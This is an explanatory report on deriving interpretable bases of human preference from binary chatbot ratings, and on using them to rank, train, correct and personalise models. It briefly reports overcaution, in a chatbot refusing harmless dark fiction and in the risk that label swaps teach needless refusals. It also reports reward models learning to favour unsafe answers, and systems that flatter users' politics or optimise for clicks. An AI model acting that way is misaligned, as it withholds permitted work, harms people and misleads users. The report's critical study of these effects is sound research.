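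The researchers repeated the procedure with two simpler sources of features. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with 32 features from each source.

| Source of the features | Average fidelity | Labels with significant fidelity | Significant labels without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding entries with the most variance | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
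| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Principal components were the hardest to name, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to name the reward heads that Luo and colleagues extracted with PCA. (Those heads came from a reward model's embeddings, so the results might differ.)

Even for the sparse autoencoder, the labels fit the features only loosely. A correlation of 0.33 means that the annotations account for about 11% of the variation in a feature's strength, although annotations limited to three values could never account for all of it. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant (a threshold calculated for this report, not taken from the paper). A label can therefore pass the significance test while missing most of what its feature responds to. Movva and colleagues treat the labels as a starting point and advise reading examples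 with a range of feature strengths.

Three machine learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features that predicted votes. By majority, they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. But "interpretable" meant the wording was clear and a reader could easily decide whether a response had the quality. The ratings are a useful check on the labels as phrases, but they don't test whether each label accurately describes its feature.

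### Comparing a direction with named concepts

A direction in embedding space can also get its name from a concept that points the same way. Eldagla and colleagues tried this with the population direction they had fitted to Community Alignment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as confidence. The average difference between the two sides gave them a direction for that concept. They then calculated its cosine with the population direction:

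cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Dividing the dot product by the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine, which depends only on the angle between them and ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.016 from zero, so even a small cosine can be larger than expected by chance.

Of eleven concepts, seven passed a comparison with 10,000 random directions: confidence (0.077), helpfulness (0.065), fluency (0.062), diversity (0.060), formatting (0.053), repetition (−0.041) and factuality (0.035). Sycophancy, safety, values and creativity did not. Eldagla and colleagues then removed the part of the population direction shared with the ready-made reward model, and repetition and factuality no longer passed, while the other five still did.

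All of these alignments are weak. A cosine of 0.077 means that less than 1% of the direction's squared length lies along the concept. This doesn't prove that confidence has little effect on the scores, because directions with a low cosine can still score responses almost identically, as those for the two halves of Community Alignment's annotators did. A better test would be to correlate a concept's scores with the population direction's scores on real responses.

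The concept directions also depend on which language model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues generated examples for six concepts twice, with the same instructions but a different model each time.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |
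| Average | 0.667 |

Too few examples can't explain the disagreement, because directions computed from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99 with each other. For repetition, the two models' directions have a negative cosine, even though both sets of examples looked correct to the researchers. Perhaps one model repeated itself by adding sentences and the other by replacing them, which would mix repetition with length only in the first model's examples.

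An average cosine of 0.667 corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees, which is a large disagreement when the alignments being measured are below 0.08. For confidence, a direction that has a cosine of 0.077 with one model's version could in principle have any cosine from −0.59 to 0.71 with the other's. In practice the results changed less than that. With the second model's examples, the concepts kept the same order, but diversity no longer passed the test. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging each concept over several models, or at least reporting which model wrote the examples.

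### How many dimensions eleven names cover

Seven passing concepts may also sound like more than they are, since the concepts overlap. Eldagla and colleagues measured the overlap by effective rank, which counts directions but gives less credit to those that nearly repeat one another. The calculation starts by placing the concept directions side by side as the columns of a table. The table's singular values measure how far the columns spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If p_i is the share of axis i in the total of the singular values, then

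effective rank = exp(−(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …))

Two directions of equal length have an effective rank of 2 if they are perpendicular (shares of ½ and ½) and 1 if they are identical (shares of 1 and 0). If their cosine is 0.98, as it was for safety and values, the shares are about 0.91 and 0.09 and the effective rank is 1.36.

The eleven concepts have distinct-sounding names, but together they had an effective rank of 3.48, so in this embedding they offer about as much variety as three or four perpendicular directions. The five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.54. A direction that aligns with several concepts may therefore be aligning with the same thing each time.

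This is a concern for the list of 21 categories, which includes clarity, comprehension, organisation and helpfulness. These are probably not four separate dimensions. But the effective rank of 3.48 can't be applied to that list, because effective rank depends on the names one starts with. When Eldagla and colleagues kept only diversity from the quality group and added six concepts about style, the resulting twelve concepts had an effective rank of 5.19.

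The overlap may also come from the measurement. A language model asked to write a safe response and an unsafe one may well make the unsafe one worse in other ways too. The embedding also came from a reward model, whose scoring direction had cosines between 0.41 and 0.49 with helpfulness, factuality, values, safety and diversity. Training a model to score responses could give all desirable qualities similar directions, even if people can easily tell safety from factuality. It would be worth repeating the calculation for all 21 categories with an embedding from a model that wasn't trained to score responses.

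### What people can report about their reasons

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features from their sparse autoencoder, which had not used the explanations. Using GPT-5 to judge matches, they found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features most active in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

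One annotator, for instance, wrote that a list made a bike route easier to follow, and the strongest feature in that pair was the use of a list. Another preferred a plot outline because it was the most structured. The strongest feature in that pair was about time management, since the outline gave each part of the story a number of minutes. GPT-5 counted this as a mismatch, although the minutes may have helped make the outline look structured.

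The gap of 27 points shows that the features capture differences people notice and mention. It is harder to tell whether those differences decided the vote, because people are good at explaining choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. The participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One person had chosen a response that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, they praised it for being specific and accurate.

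So an explanation can fit a response well even if the person voted against it. But the experiment is limited as evidence about people's reasons. Participants couldn't see both responses on the second page, so they may have had a reason for their choice and forgotten which response they picked. Some of their justifications drew on the response they had actually chosen. The pairs also came from HH-RLHF, and participants agreed with its original labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close. People might notice a swap more often when they care about the result.

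An older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu describes, deals more directly with the reasons people give for their choices. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When they explained their choices, they talked about differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. We know these explanations were wrong only because the researchers had made the stockings identical.

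### Changing one quality at a time

The same approach could establish whether a quality of AI responses affects how people vote. Researchers would change one quality of a response, keep everything else the same, and see whether people's choices changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal rewrite as the answer that would have resulted if one attribute had been different and all the other influences on the answer had stayed the same. Nobody can produce that answer exactly, so the paper approximates it with a language model's rewrites.

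*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with human raters. Participants chose between two variants of a text, one of which contained more words that learning from human feedback has probably made chatbots overuse. They chose this variant 52.4% of the time, a small effect but statistically significant with about 4,000 choices.

The word "nuanced" seemed to have the opposite effect. In pairs where the variant contained it, people chose the version with more of the listed words 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it shows how one name for a group of features can hide opposite effects.

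Experiments are easier on reward models, which can score thousands of rewrites. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one response above another. To test each reason, they had a language model add the behaviour cited to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The table gives GPT-4o's results for three reward models, based on 300 pairs with three reasons each.

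| Reward model | Reason predicts which response scored higher | Adding it raises the score | Removing it lowers the score | Both edits work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 79.2% | 49.8% | 44.3% | 35.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 48.8% | 46.9% | 38.1% |

The reasons predicted the model's preference about three times in four, but only a little over a third of them passed both edits. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter would pass. Smaller models that He and colleagues trained on the results of earlier edits did better, but their reasons still passed only 38% to 48% of the time.

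These results concern GPT-4o, the model that wrote the reasons behind the 21 categories, doing much the same job. They show that a reason can predict a preference well and still have little to do with it. But the preferences were those of reward models, so we can't infer from them how often GPT-4o is wrong about people. Some of the failures may also come from the rewriting. For example, a model asked to remove flattery may also make the response shorter or stiffer. He and colleagues mention an earlier method by Reber and colleagues that corrects for this by rewriting twice, first removing a quality and then putting it back. This gives two rewritten texts to compare, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

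A response's style and its relevance can both affect its score, so it is important to separate the two. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, built a measure of how well a response reflects the prompt's intent, meant to be separate from artefacts such as length and an agreeable tone. They tested it on 300 human-preferred responses and on rewrites that kept the facts but changed the style. The measure scored the original higher than the rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases, but its accuracy in distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones was near 50%. Even if "reflects the prompt's intent" is an accurate name, that quality alone didn't predict which response people chose.

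Nobody seems to have tested the 21 categories by varying one at a time and seeing how people vote. To test clarity, researchers could rewrite a few hundred Chatbot Arena responses to be clearer or less clear, have one group of people confirm that accuracy, length and tone had stayed the same, and have another group vote. If the clearer versions won much more often, clarity would be a cause of preferences and not just a good description of winners. Because the result would be an average over many votes, it wouldn't show that clarity decided the particular 48% of votes for which GPT-4o gave it as a reason.

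## Whether a basis lets people steer a model

A basis can be useful even if it isn't unique and some of its names are wrong. Developers could use one to diagnose a chatbot's weaknesses, train the chatbot towards a single quality, edit the ratings before training, or set weights for each user. Personalising a chatbot doesn't require named dimensions, since every choice of axes predicts the same votes, but a developer can't sensibly correct ratings along a dimension without knowing what it measures.

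### Ranking chatbots on one preference

Chatbot leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each vote raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, and an unexpected result moves them further. The expected share of votes for chatbot A against chatbot B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes.

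Vodrahalli and colleagues calculate a separate chatbot rating for each of their categories, which they call preference-specific Elo. The conciseness rating uses only the comparisons in which GPT-4o gave conciseness as a reason for the vote. In their Chatbot Arena data from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from fourth overall to first on conciseness, while GPT-4 drops from first to third and Google's PaLM 2 from sixth to fourteenth. A developer who needs short answers might therefore choose a chatbot that ranks lower overall.

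GPT-4o's input included which response had won when it gave its reasons, so the conciseness subset should consist almost entirely of votes that the more concise response won. A chatbot's conciseness rating therefore leaves out most of the votes it lost for being too brief.

Suppose chatbot A gives the shorter answer in 90 of 100 comparisons with chatbot B. People choose the shorter answer 40% of the time, and GPT-4o attributes half of those choices to conciseness.

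| Chatbot | Times it gave the shorter answer | Wins with the shorter answer | Wins labelled "concise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 36 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 2 |

A wins 18 of the 20 comparisons in the subset, which gives it a lead of about 380 points on conciseness. But it wins only 42 of the full 100, because people usually prefer the longer answer. If they chose the shorter answer 10% of the time, the subset would be smaller, but A would still win 90% of it. A's high conciseness rating therefore means that it often gives the shorter answer, not that people like its brevity.

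A chatbot's general strength also affects the rating. If A and B gave the shorter answer equally often but A won 80% of all votes, A would also win 80% of the votes labelled "concise". This may partly explain GPT-4's third place. Alpaca 13B, a small model outside the overall top six, comes second on conciseness and first on concentration, perhaps because brevity and focus are the most likely explanations when a weak chatbot wins.

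Some of the rankings also depend on very few votes. Only about 250 comparisons have the humour label, and there are at least 14 chatbots, so the average chatbot appears in at most 36 of these comparisons. With 36 votes, the standard error of a rating is roughly 60 points, but the published rankings have no margins of error. The rankings also include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which didn't exist in 2023, so those names must be mistakes.

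A fairer method would select comparisons without looking at the votes. To study conciseness, researchers could take every pair whose responses differ clearly in length and count how often each chatbot wins when its response is shorter. They could do the same for other qualities using sparse autoencoder features, which are computed from the responses alone.

### Training towards one category

To test whether the categories can guide training, Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned two small chatbots, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, on each category separately. They trained on half of the comparisons in a category and tested on the other half. They used direct preference optimisation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

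A language model then judged the responses against six criteria written for the category, three desirable and three undesirable. A response's score was the number of desirable criteria it met minus the number of undesirable ones, so it could range from −3 to 3. The table lists the significant changes in average score.

| Training category | Qwen2 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | +0.59 | +0.74 |
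| Engagement | +0.53 | +0.58 |
| Humour | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Innovation | +0.64 | – |
| Diversity | – | +0.55 |
| Customisation | – | +0.30 |
| Context | +0.22 | – |
| Practicality | – | +0.21 |
| Environment | – | +0.16 |
| Efficiency | – | +0.14 |
| Helpfulness | – | +0.12 |
| Follows instructions | −0.21 | – |
| Clarity | – | −0.22 |
| Direction | – | −0.31 |

Vodrahalli and colleagues' table shows significant improvements in 14 of 42 combinations of model and category, which is 33%. They report significant improvements for nearly 40% of preferences, but the table supports that figure only if the three significant declines are counted too. With 42 tests, one or two of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

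The clearest success is conciseness, which improved in both models. Training on it shortened responses by about 60%, a result that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Engagement and humour also improved in both models. These are mostly matters of style, which LoRA can change more easily than factual knowledge, as the researchers point out.

"Learning a canonical basis of human preferences from binary ratings" also suggests that some categories had too few examples, but this can't explain the result for clarity. Clarity is the largest category, with about 4,400 training comparisons, and Ministral's responses still became less clear. A winning response only had to be clearer than its rival. The winning responses came from chatbots of 2023, and Ministral may already have written more clearly than they did.

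The experiment lacks a control group trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Training on any sample of Arena votes might have made the chatbots more engaging, so the experiment doesn't show that the engagement category caused the improvement. The conciseness result is more convincing because a random sample would probably not have cut the length of responses by 60%.

### Whether one quality moves alone

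In linear algebra, changing one coordinate of a vector leaves the others as they are. A developer using a basis of preferences to steer a model would like the same control, for example to make a chatbot more concise without making it colder or less accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test whether their basis allows this, because they judged each fine-tuned model only on the category it had trained on.

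The paper's example suggests that training on conciseness changed other qualities too. A user asks what constraints make a model's weights easier to interpret. Before this training, Qwen2 7B listed six approaches and explained each. Afterwards it described only two, sparse models and decision trees. Some users would welcome the shorter answer, but it is less thorough, and thoroughness is the second most common category on the list.

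The training data make such effects likely. Most comparisons have two categories, so GPT-4o also attributed many of the votes labelled "concise" to clarity or accuracy. The winning responses may share other qualities that nobody labelled, and the model can learn all of them in training.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures steering errors by representing a requested change to a text as a movement in a space with several dimensions. It separates miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction, from side effects, which are changes in other directions. Suppose someone asks for a text to be one unit more concise and otherwise the same, and the rewrite is 0.7 units more concise and 0.4 units colder. The miscalibration is 0.3 and the side effect is 0.4. The paper found side effects even in strong language models. Reinforcement learning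 reduced the overall error but didn't eliminate side effects.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader set of checks. It compares a steered model with the original on the same prompts and measures changes in language quality, task performance and safety, as well as the target trait.

The natural test of the 21 categories would be a 21-by-21 table, with each row showing how training on one category changed the scores on all of them. If the large changes were all on the diagonal, developers could adjust the categories separately. If training on clarity, organisation and comprehension produced nearly identical rows, developers could adjust those three only together.

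### Correcting the ratings

A developer can also look for preferences that a model should not learn. Movva and colleagues found one in more recent Chatbot Arena data, where a response that refuses the user's request has a predicted win rate 31 points lower than one that doesn't. This was the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. They read the pairs in which the feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and that people had overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe alternative.

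A related feature, avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay, counts 14 points against a response. This effect remained when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so the voters weren't only objecting to being refused.

To correct the ratings, Movva and colleagues sorted the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the strongest cases. They then trained a reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that includes safety questions. Without any swaps, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 swaps, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its performance on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of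 error.

This is the strongest evidence that a learned list of features can help people control a model. The researchers found the problem without knowing what to look for, traced it to particular votes, and changed the result by editing a small part of the data.

Still, the reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong after the edit. The test covered only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained with it would be. The swapped labels also record the developer's view of what people should have preferred, rather than what they did prefer. That is easy to defend for dangerous requests but harder in borderline cases. In one of the paper's strongest examples, a chatbot declined to write a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. It declined because the story implied harmful acts, though a developer might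 reasonably regard it as ordinary dark fiction. Swapping such votes could teach a model to refuse harmless requests, so an edit like this needs a separate test for needless refusals.

The same edit changes the leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Elo ratings with 1,000 votes swapped, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Refusing toxic requests evidently lowers a chatbot's ranking.

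None of the 21 categories mentions refusals or safety. Vodrahalli and colleagues used older votes, so the preference for unsafe answers may have been weaker in their data, but their method would also have tended to hide it. GPT-4o had to phrase each reason as a wish for more of something, so a vote against a refusal could appear under "follows instructions", which sounds like a preference any developer would want to encourage. Inverse Constitutional AI, which derives written principles from votes, also missed the preference for unsafe answers when Movva and colleagues ran it on Arena data.

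Other datasets can have the opposite effect. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests counts 14 points against a response. Developers often combine datasets for training, and combining these two without checking would reward and penalise the same behaviour.

### A rule that fits the votes for the wrong reason

Editing is harder when the reason for a preference is unclear. One such case is Community Alignment's sustainability feature, which counts 34 points against a response and appears in 13% of pairs. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing response began with choosing a host that uses renewable energy.

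A reward model trained on votes like these could learn to penalise irrelevant answers or to penalise any talk of sustainability. If the topic is nearly always irrelevant in the training data, the two rules make the same predictions there. But when someone asks how to cut their household's carbon emissions, a model that had learned to penalise talk of sustainability would mark down the responses that answered the question.

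The problem extends beyond sustainability. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models tend to learn surface features because they rely on patterns across similar examples. In mathematics, for instance, such a model may reward a detailed solution instead of a correct one.

For sustainability, collecting comparisons on prompts where it matters would be a better remedy than swapping the labels, which would reward environmental advice in answers to questions about evening wear. The two rules make different predictions on those prompts. Movva and colleagues recommend choosing new responses with such risks in mind. Irrelevance may not fully explain the annotators' votes, because the size of the effect also varies with their country and political outlook. More comparisons would also help settle whether it does.

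### Turning a person's weights into responses

A reward model with personal weights only scores responses. To personalise a chatbot, a developer also needs a way to produce responses that score highly for a given person. Training a separate chatbot for every possible set of weights would be impossible, so Bose and colleagues point to earlier work that trains one chatbot for each basis reward and mixes them when a user asks a question.

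A standard result explains why this can work. RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If π_0(y) is the original probability of a response y and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal chatbot for basis reward r_k has

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp(r_k(y) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now raise each chatbot's probability to the power of the user's weight for that reward, and multiply the results. If the weights add up to 1, as they do in LoRe, this gives

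π_1(y)^w_1 × … × π_K(y)^w_K ∝ π_0(y) × exp((w_1r_1(y) + … + w_Kr_K(y)) / β)

which is the ideal chatbot for that user's own reward. It requires K trained chatbots, however many users there are.

Dan's weights of about 0.67 and 0.33 imply a mild preference for warmth. Suppose the original chatbot is equally likely to give two responses that differ only in warmth, by one unit, and β is 1. The chatbot trained on the first basis reward would give the warmer response 88% of the time, and the one trained on the second would give it 12% of the time. The mixture gives it about two times in three, which is how often Dan chose the warmer response. In practice, developers mix the probabilities of each next word or average the chatbots' internal weights, which only approximates this result.

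Shenfeld and colleagues avoid training several chatbots. In one set of experiments, they used best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses, scores each with the user's reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. This works even with a chatbot that the developer can't modify, but it can only choose from the responses the chatbot generates. In another set, they used value-augmented sampling, which estimates the eventual reward as the chatbot writes and uses that estimate to influence the choice of each word. Both methods work with any reward for a person, including one made by reweighting the reward heads from Luo and colleagues' work.

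None of these methods requires the basis rewards to have names. Bose and colleagues see this as an advantage because people find it hard to put their tastes into words, let alone into numerical weights. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method, PReF, with letting people describe what they want, using PRISM, whose participants had written their own instructions for a chatbot. Responses that followed these instructions beat the default ones 61.9% of the time, while responses from PReF won 76.7% after five ratings and 80.2% after ten. But language models playing the participants both gave the ratings and judged the responses, so the comparison is weak evidence of how real people would judge.

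Researchers can use an existing dataset to test a reward model on votes a person has already cast, but that person isn't available to judge a new response. Bose and colleagues explain that this is why researchers so often fall back on language models as judges. These models may favour whatever most people like and miss the minority tastes that personalisation is supposed to serve.

### PReF's test with volunteers

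In one test, 28 volunteers chose PReF's personalised responses over GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This test is valuable because real people judged newly written text. Its design affects what one can conclude from it. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. PReF selected the comparisons it used to learn each volunteer's weights, but the test prompts were random. Volunteers could also say they preferred neither response, which counted as a tie.

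The base rewards came from simulated users who differed in how long, formal, humorous, polite, enthusiastic, confident and engaging they wanted a response to be. Since Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-4o, they had it revise its default response many times, each time with randomly chosen traits, and picked the revision that scored highest for each volunteer.

The average of 67% hides a wide spread. Some participants chose the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven traits may not have covered what the second group cared about. (Their appendix describes results for 25 participants, not 28.)

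The personalised response, unlike the default one, had also been revised, which may have helped it win regardless of the volunteer's tastes.

Both responses had to be a single paragraph, so the volunteers never chose between a list and prose, the preference on which Community Alignment's annotators differ most. A similar test that let format vary might show a larger benefit from personal weights, and it would use a preference found in real people's votes.

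How strongly a system responds to a person's ratings matters too. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a test for reward models that adapt to a few example comparisons. The researchers reverse a fraction r of the examples and check how often the model follows the reversed preference on new pairs. The calibration error is the average of

|share of new pairs on which the model follows the reversed preference − r|

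over eleven values of r from 0 to 1. If 30% of the examples favour cold responses and the model favours cold responses on 5% of new pairs, the error at that point is 25 percentage points. A chatbot built on that model would treat someone with mixed feelings about warmth as if they always wanted it.

### Which tastes to personalise

A system that learns every preference it can from ratings may learn some that the developer or the user would rather it ignored. If people choose responses that agree with their politics, personal weights will steer the model towards agreeing with each of them more. Movva and colleagues cite this risk of echo chambers, along with the risk that a system optimises for what people click on instead of what they say they want.

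Movva and colleagues propose personalising only features that seem safe, such as format, and keeping all other features the same for everyone. Someone who likes paragraphs would get more paragraphs, but the substance of an answer about abortion would be the same whoever asked. They accept that methods without such limits may predict votes better.

Unnamed rewards are enough to personalise a chatbot, but restricting which tastes it adapts to requires features that people can name and inspect. Suppose one unnamed basis reward favours both paragraphs and conservative views, because the two went together in the training responses. Adjusting its weight for a reader who dislikes lists would also change the politics of the answers they get. Choosing different axes could separate the two preferences, but only if someone knew they were mixed.

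Selecting responses for one feature, even a named one, can also select for other features. For example, a chatbot may write in paragraphs mainly when it discusses values and use lists mainly when it gives practical steps. Selecting its responses for paragraphs would then also select for discussion of values. As with training on a single category, a developer would have to check what else changes in the responses before calling a feature low-risk.

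There is also a case against limiting personalisation to format. Zhang and colleagues imagine two groups of grieving users, one wanting religious comfort and the other secular, and a choice between paragraphs and lists would help neither. The tastes that are safest to personalise may also be the least important. A system could let users request religious comfort openly instead of inferring their beliefs from their votes. This would still require a named dimension, but the user would decide when to apply it.

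### Dimensions chosen in advance

Developers can also skip the search for a basis and decide which qualities to measure. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a reward model with one head for overall preference and others for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. All the heads use the same internal representation of a response, so training one kind of head can improve the scores from the other.

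The paper's theory assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. This is reasonable for qualities that nearly everyone wants, but less so for tastes that divide people, such as Ana and Ben's views on warmth, which cancel out in the pooled preference.

*RLBFF* (2025) uses yes-or-no judgements of whether a response satisfies a stated principle, instead of asking only which response is better. The training data therefore record which quality each judgement is about, which a binary rating leaves out. The paper compares this approach with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses, so the main difference is the form of the feedback. It also includes a version with helpfulness as the only principle, in which a response counts as helpful if all three annotators rated it mostly or perfectly helpful. Comparing against that version can show whether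 using many principles improves on using one.

When the dimensions are chosen in advance, a developer knows what each score is supposed to measure and can collect separate ratings to check it. The developer can also reuse the same dimensions on a new dataset, whereas Movva and colleagues have to learn and name a new list each time. But somebody has to think of every dimension. A team that measured helpfulness, correctness and coherence in Arena data would have had no score for the voters' dislike of refusals, and might have mistaken it for a wish for more helpful answers.

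A learned basis is better for finding unexpected influences on people's votes, while a chosen one is better for measuring and adjusting them. For example, a developer could use a sparse autoencoder to discover that refusals affect votes, write a principle that separates justified refusals from needless ones, and collect yes-or-no judgements on it. The resulting score would be more precise than the original feature, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal.
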